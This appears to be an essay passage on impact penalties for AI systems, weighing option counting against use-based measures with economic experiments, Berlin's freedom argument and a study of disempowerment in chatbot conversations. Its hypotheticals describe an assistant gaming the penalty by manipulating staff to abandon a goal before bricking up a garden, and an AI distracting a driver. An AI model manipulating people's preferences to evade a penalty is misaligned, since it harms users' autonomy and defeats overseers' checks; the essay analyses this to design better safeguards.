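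The theory can't settle the matter by definition either. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post in the series, a reader worried that it was a tautology to say that nothing is a big deal unless it affects our ability to get what we want. Turner agreed, but thought it worth saying because earlier work on impact had concentrated on objects and states. Someone who thinks freedom matters in itself can still reply that things other than "impact" in this sense can make a loss bad.

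Another reader described an alien planet whose joy and suffering balance so that we would be exactly neutral about its existence. We then learn that it was vaporised long ago. Our options are unchanged, and by our own values the world is no better or worse, but the reader thought the news would still feel like a big deal. Turner replied that it would feel to him like learning a fact. The disagreement shows that such feelings establish little, since people may mean different things by "a big deal".

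Relying on how well people *think* they can get what they want also creates a problem. Turner gave the example of a driver who will soon realise they are heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of their prospects, so an AI that tried to keep the estimate high would have a reason to distract them. He concluded that his definitions weren't yet precise enough for an AI to pursue directly. A penalty should therefore count the options people actually lose, including losses they never discover.

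### Zero, equal or a small floor

A designer has three main policies for a goal that nobody plausibly has: give it no weight, give it the same weight as every other goal, or give all goals a small minimum weight, or floor, and plausible goals more. The floor resembles the plain count in Garnett's two-part measure.

With zero weight, the robot may permanently destroy something that somebody later needs, as it did with the far-away vase. With equal weight, the robot gives up useful work to protect things nobody wants, and a designer who gets tired of the detours may weaken the whole penalty.

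For a rough comparison, suppose a robot comes across 1,000 shortcuts that each save 0.1 points and each close an option that looks useless. One of those options will turn out to matter. Under the equal-weight policy, a penalty strong enough to protect the library also protects all 1,000 options, so the robot takes no shortcuts. The floor in the table equals the expected loss per shortcut, which is the loss from closing the option that matters divided by 1,000.

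| Policy | Net result if the mistake costs 50 points | Net result if it costs 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | +50 | −400 |
| Equal weight | 0 | 0 |
| Floor equal to the expected loss | +50 | 0 |

The floor does best because it is 0.05 points in the first case, which is less than the shortcut saves, and 0.5 points in the second, which is more than the shortcut saves. With a floor of 0.5, the robot would still close a useless-looking option to gain 10 points, but not to save a few seconds.

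These results depend on estimating how likely a mistake is and how many points it would lose. A designer who expected the mistake to lose 50 points when it actually lost 500 would set the floor too low and do as badly as with zero weight. This is a reason for a higher floor where the loss is permanent and there is little evidence about what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting the robot learn and unlearn what people want, at adjustable rates. A robot that gradually unlearned would be less likely to dismiss a goal permanently just because nobody had pursued it recently.

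A floor also gets harder to set as the list of goals grows. Suppose there are a million implausible goals alongside plausible goals with a total weight of 1. If each implausible goal gets a floor of 0.0001, together they weigh 100, so an action that ruins 1% of them counts as badly as one that ruins every plausible goal. Capping their total weight at 0.01 would leave each with only a hundred-millionth, which protects almost nothing. The designer has to group similar goals, and deciding which differences between them matter again requires some knowledge of what people care about.

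As with the ten cupboards, designers who value freedom in itself and designers who care only about use might choose very similar floors for a robot in an unfamiliar office. But after years of good evidence that nobody will ever need the cupboard, only those who value freedom in itself would still deduct a noticeable amount for jamming its door.

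## Options people want without using, and options they have stopped wanting

A penalty that gives less weight to goals nobody plausibly has can only work if we know which goals people have, and that isn't always clear from what they do. Someone who will never leave her home town may still care a great deal about being free to emigrate. People also sometimes stop wanting an option only because somebody has talked them out of it, and its loss may then look harmless when it isn't.

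### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value the right to decide, apart from what they gain by deciding. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed the standard method in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, and Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan for *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

Participants play in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a risky project and can keep this right or hand it to the other, the agent. Whoever has the right chooses between two projects, which usually favour different players, and pays for effort. An effort of 50 gives the project a 50% chance of success. The principal also states the lowest effort the agent must make for her to hand over the right. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving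 it up.

The experimenters then turn her answers into two lotteries, without telling her where the numbers come from. One lottery matches the chances and payoffs of keeping the right, and the other matches those of giving it up at the lowest effort she would accept. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would take instead. She has nothing to decide in either lottery, so if she cares only about the payoffs, the two should be worth the same to her. If she values the second lottery more, the difference is what she was willing to give up to make the decision herself.

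Suppose a principal would choose an effort of 50 herself and demands at least 40 from the agent. In one of the games, keeping the right to decide then gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points, while giving it up gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. If she values the first lottery as much as a sure 140 points and the second as much as a sure 160, the right to decide is worth 20 points to her.

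Ferreira and colleagues analysed the choices of 274 principals. On average, they valued the second lottery 19 to 42 points (13% to 25%) more, depending on the country and the version of the game. In the original Swiss data, the difference was 27 points. In France and Japan together, 89% of principals placed a positive value on the right.

This is good evidence that people will give up money to decide for themselves, but it isn't evidence that they value options they never use. A principal who keeps the right to decide uses it to choose the project and the effort.

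Ferreira and colleagues replaced the agent with a computer program, so principals could no longer be trying to escape another person's decisions or to have power over somebody. Principals still valued the right to decide at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The researchers call the remaining motive self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decisions. They found no clear sign that independence from other people or power over them made the right more valuable.

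An earlier experiment with a different design found instead that people do value independence. It also found that they weren't motivated by freedom of choice, in the sense of having two alternatives rather than only one.

If self-reliance is what people value, losing the cupboard hardly matters. After the cupboard door jams, a worker who goes to the library is still carrying out her own decision. A robot that assigned everyone to the room they would have chosen anyway would take away much more of what the principals paid for.

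Later work suggests that the preference is common but varies a lot. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that how much people value deciding depends on the stakes, the risk and the domain, such as whether they face losses. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025) reports that people in nine countries widely prefer to choose for themselves even when choosing brings no other benefit, though how strongly they prefer it differs starkly by country.

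*Freedom counts* (2025), a survey by Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, is closer to the cupboard case because it asked about sets of options. In it, 4,902 people in ten countries compared these sets as outside observers. An overwhelming majority gave answers that implied they value freedom intrinsically, and a large majority judged how much freedom a set offers by the number of options in it. So the counting rule that Pattanaik and Xu called naive is close to how many people think about freedom. But someone can agree that the staff have less freedom without the cupboard and still not think the door is worth a detour. As outside observers, the respondents also didn't have to give up anything of their own to keep an option open.

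### Doors that shrink

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) studied people who did have to pay to keep options open. Players of their computer game had 100 clicks and three doors. Clicking on a door opened a room, and each click inside it paid a small random amount of money. Switching rooms used a click that could have earned money.

For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, a door shrank by a fifteenth of its width with each click they made elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 clicks. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

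In the first experiment, which had 157 participants, every room paid an average of 3 cents per click, so the most profitable strategy was to pick a room and stay there. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors stayed available and 16.70 times when the doors could disappear. They earned 8% less than the best strategy would have earned in the first case and 14% less in the second.

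Some switching was reasonable, because players had to find out what the rooms paid. In the second experiment, Shin and Ariely therefore gave some players a full practice round and told others that all the rooms had the same average payoff. These players switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door had much the same effect as before. The threat also made players slower to give up on a room. They first did so after about 27 of their 50 clicks, compared with about 10 when the doors weren't under threat. In the third experiment, charging players 3 cents per switch didn't remove the effect either.

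The last experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility. Some players could bring back any door that had disappeared, in some cases for free. Players with free recovery lost nothing by letting a door go, because they could restore it and enter the room with a single click, as if it had never disappeared. They still switched 10.38 times on average, closer to the 12.76 switches of players whose doors disappeared for good than to the 6.06 of players whose doors were always available. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option, not seeking the benefits of having more of them. The experiment divided only 91 people into five groups, so this explanation is less certain than the basic effect.

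Others have replicated the basic effect and found limits to it. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When every room gave the same number of points on average, people tended to keep four to six rooms. When some rooms averaged 5 points per click and others only 1 or 3, people tended to keep one to three. They were much more willing to let options go once they could tell which ones were worse, as people easily can when comparing an empty cupboard with a library.

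Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) argue in *Foraging for Alternatives* that the behaviour may be less foolish than it looks. They moved the game to three imaginary casinos, where 63 students played slot machines. According to rumour, one casino's machines paid more the longer a player stayed, another's paid less, and the third's paid the same. The rumours did not affect the actual payoffs. In the casino with supposedly stable payoffs, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was larger where players expected their current machine to pay less over time.

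Keeping alternatives open makes sense for an animal whose current food patch will soon be empty, and people may have learned the same habit from jobs and friendships that didn't last. The habit would then be generally useful, even if it lost people money in Shin and Ariely's game.

### Value, preference or mistake?

At most, these experiments show that people value options or decisions, and they may sometimes be mistaken to do so. The experiments can't show that options have value in themselves, just as the fact that people pay for horoscopes isn't evidence that the stars influence their lives.

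Much of the behaviour in the door game was most plausibly a mistake. Shin and Ariely told players to earn as much as possible, yet the players with free recovery gave up money to prevent losses that they could have reversed at any time. Most would probably have switched less if somebody had pointed this out. A defender could reply that avoiding the unpleasant feeling of watching a door disappear is worth a few cents. But a robot could spare the staff that feeling by jamming the cupboard when nobody was looking, and if freedom matters in itself, the loss would still matter.

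It is harder to call the principals mistaken, since someone may simply prefer to earn a little less and run her own project. But the principals couldn't see the price of that choice, because they never learned that one lottery stood for keeping the right and the other for giving it up. Showing people what they had given up and asking whether they would do it again would make it easier to tell a settled preference from a mistake.

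### Counting the wish as one more preference

Critics who think that only the use of options matters can easily account for people who want options they will never take, by counting that wish among the things people want. If a worker wants the garden to stay open, closing it frustrates her wish, even if she would never have gone there.

The test for a bare option loss asks whether an option is the best one for some goal, and it needs a small change to cover options people want without using. The woman who will never leave her home town wants to be free to emigrate, and she already has that freedom while she stays at home, so emigrating isn't the best way to achieve any of her goals. The test's goals should therefore include wishes to have options, as well as wishes that people could satisfy by taking them.

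A designer who includes such wishes has to avoid counting the same value twice. In the earlier example with the staff's two goals, losing the garden takes away 2.5 points of expected use. Suppose the staff would give up 3 points to keep it open. Presumably 2.5 of those points reflect their expected use, and only 0.5 reflects the wish to have the garden regardless of use. The total loss is then 3 points, not 5.5. Bartling and colleagues separate these two parts in a similar way, by comparing what people give up for a right with the payoffs it brings them.

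An instrumentalist can count such a wish without sharing the belief behind it. We might go to some trouble to return a person's lucky coin without believing in luck. Similarly, a designer could protect an option because someone thinks freedom is good in itself, even if the designer disagrees.

This seems a good reply, and it reduces the practical difference between Carter and his critics. If most people care about freedom as such, somebody will want to keep many of the options that look useless. The two sides still disagree about the cupboard, because nobody in the office wants to keep that option.

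Valuing an option only because somebody wants it also creates a new problem, because we could then make its loss harmless by getting rid of the want.

### Becoming free by wanting less

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin treated negative freedom roughly as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he rejected this definition because it implied that a ruler could make his subjects free by conditioning them not to want whatever he withheld. Berlin instead defined freedom by the choices open to people.

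Carter and Kramer (2008) set out the purest version of this approach in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*. Under their definition, a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent it. Since desires play no part in this definition, losing a desire can't by itself make anyone freer.

Their article replied to Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's 2007 article, *Counterfactual success and negative freedom*. The title refers to the idea that people are free to do something if they would succeed if they tried. This test is hard to apply without considering preferences, because we have to imagine people trying to do things they don't want to do.

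Suppose a manager leaves the garden gate open because nobody shows much interest in the garden, but would lock it if a worker became fond of the place (the example comes from neither side). Whether a worker who doesn't care about the garden is free to go in depends on which preferences we imagine her having when she tries. She succeeds if she wanders in without caring, but if she wants to go in, the manager locks the gate first.

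Carter and Kramer's definition can handle at least part of this, because it includes other people's dispositions as well as their conduct. The manager's readiness to lock the gate may already make the worker unfree to do some things, such as visiting the garden regularly because she loves it. If she becomes fond of the garden and he locks the gate, her new preference reduces her freedom only because he responds to it.

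Dowding and van Hees (2008) explain in their response, *Counterfactual success again*, that they want a conception of freedom that will eventually let us measure how free groups within a society, and different societies, are relative to each other. That aim favours definitions that researchers could apply, and finding out how everybody would respond to every possible action would be very hard.

A designer can use Berlin's point without settling this dispute. An assistant shouldn't be able to improve its score just by reducing what people want.

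### The garden

Suppose the office has an AI assistant that talks to the staff every day. It would earn 1 point of reward for bricking up the garden and using the space for storage. The staff's two goals are equally likely, as before, with the library best for goal 1 and the garden best for goal 2. The expected value of their best available place, V, is then 9 with the garden and 6.5 without it. If the penalty deducts the full loss of 2.5, the assistant scores higher by leaving the garden alone.

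But the assistant could change the staff's goals first. For several weeks, it mentions wasps, dwells on the weather and praises the library, until everyone has given up goal 2. It then bricks up the garden. The table shows the results, using the same invented values for the places as before.

| How we measure the staff's position | At the start | After the persuasion | After the garden closes |
|---|---|---|---|
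| V by their original goals | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |
| V by their current goals | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of places | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Closing the garden is no loss by the staff's current goals, because the library is worth 10 to them and the garden only 4, so the assistant gets its extra point with no penalty. The loss is still 2.5 by their original goals, and by a simple count they have lost one option in three.

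The persuasion also raises V from 9 to 10 before anything closes, because the library satisfies goal 1 more fully than the garden satisfied goal 2. This is an instance of Berlin's problem, and it means that an assistant rewarded for increasing V, as measured by people's current goals, would have a reason to talk them into wanting whatever is easiest to provide.

A careful designer might answer that the loss of the garden still isn't bare after the persuasion, because the definition includes goals that people plausibly *will* have. If the staff have a 20% chance of returning to goal 2, under which the garden is worth 8 and the library 3, the expected loss is 1 point. This helps, but a more persuasive assistant could also make the staff less likely to ever change their minds.

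Persuading people to stop wanting an option doesn't change a count of places, or Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power when that measure weights every possible goal equally. But if the AI gradually learns what people want and weights their goals accordingly, it can reduce the penalty by influencing the preferences it learns from.

That is a strong practical argument for some counting, because it works even for designers who think options matter only through their use. But a count protects the cupboard exactly as much as the garden, although nobody talked the staff out of wanting the cupboard. The count also stays the same if the assistant puts everyone off the garden and then leaves it open. The assistant's fault lies partly in how it changed people's minds, which a count of places doesn't measure.

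### Fixing the goals before the AI acts

One way to prevent this is to record people's goals before the AI starts and use them to calculate every later loss. The assistant then gains nothing by talking the staff out of goal 2, because closing the garden still adds a penalty of 2.5. This protects the garden without counting it as a bare option. The cupboard still gets no protection, as people who care only about use would expect.

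But people also change their goals for good reasons. Suppose some of the staff take up photography a year later and turn the cupboard into a darkroom. The recorded goals still give the cupboard no value, so the robot could jam the door of a room that people now use every day. The robot would also keep protecting the garden even if everybody had lost interest in it without the assistant's influence.

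The designer could update the goals for every change that the AI didn't cause. This applies the usual baseline to what people want, using the goals the staff would have now if the assistant had done nothing. The update would include the photographers' new goal but not the loss of interest that the assistant caused.

Predicting what people would have wanted is much harder than predicting whether a vase would have broken. This baseline also makes no allowance for good influence. If the assistant truthfully tells the staff that the garden soil is contaminated, they may stop wanting to go there. The penalty would still protect their access to the garden, because they would have wanted to go there if the assistant had said nothing. To deal with such cases, the designer has to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which requires judging what counts as a fair way to change somebody's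 mind.

Fixed goals can also be wrong from the start. The staff may have come from an office where another assistant had already put them off gardens, so their original goals would give the garden no value. Giving every option a small minimum weight helps only a little. If the minimum made the penalty for losing the garden 0.05 points, an assistant that could gain 1 point by bricking it up would still do so. A minimum high enough to stop the assistant would also protect the cupboard against any shortcut worth less than a point.

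Recording goals in advance therefore does more than counting to prevent this kind of manipulation, as long as the designer can update the goals fairly. Counting is still a useful backup when we have reason to doubt the record.

### Influence in real conversations

AI assistants already have conversations in which they could influence what people value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, work at Anthropic.

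They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, not passing preferences. In one of their examples, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead that person about which species live there, pressure them into thinking economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

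On this definition, a prisoner with very few options can be empowered, as long as they understand their situation and act on their own values. The definition is therefore quite different from measures that count what people can reach or achieve.

The researchers couldn't usually see a user's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When they checked the ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level.

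A severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the AI had agreed too readily with what the user already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of some kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (less than 1%).

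The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had acted on distorted beliefs. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them. The researchers didn't detect any actual distortion of value judgements, the category closest to the garden case.

This is only weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. The main signs the researchers could look for were regret and resentment, and people whose values have changed, like the staff who no longer care about the garden, may feel neither. The researchers also could study only one conversation at a time, so they would probably miss persuasion that took weeks. Their rating for value judgements focused on users who hand moral questions over to the AI, but the office staff never asked the assistant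 what they should value.

People's approval isn't a reliable safeguard either. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that training on short-term approval may be a weakness, though they recognise that people may really want to defer to an AI. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why.

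Under their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but now has GPS isn't disempowered, because they no longer need the skill for either. This closely resembles the view that losing the cupboard is harmless because some other place is better for every purpose. A measure that counted everything people can do would treat the forgotten skill as a loss.

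Leaving out the loss of star navigation seems right for most people, who will never need it. But a sailor whose GPS might fail far from land needs the skill as a backup. The researchers' definition could count her loss, since she might need the skill to act on her values if her GPS failed. But a study of individual conversations is unlikely to reveal which users will one day need a skill they are losing.

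The definition also separates the assistant's two actions in the garden case. Talking the staff out of wanting the garden could disempower them even if the gate stayed open, because their judgement would no longer reflect their own values. Bricking up the garden afterwards needn't disempower them any further in this sense, since people can be empowered within whatever options they have. Counting places gives the opposite result, because only bricking up the garden removes one of the three.
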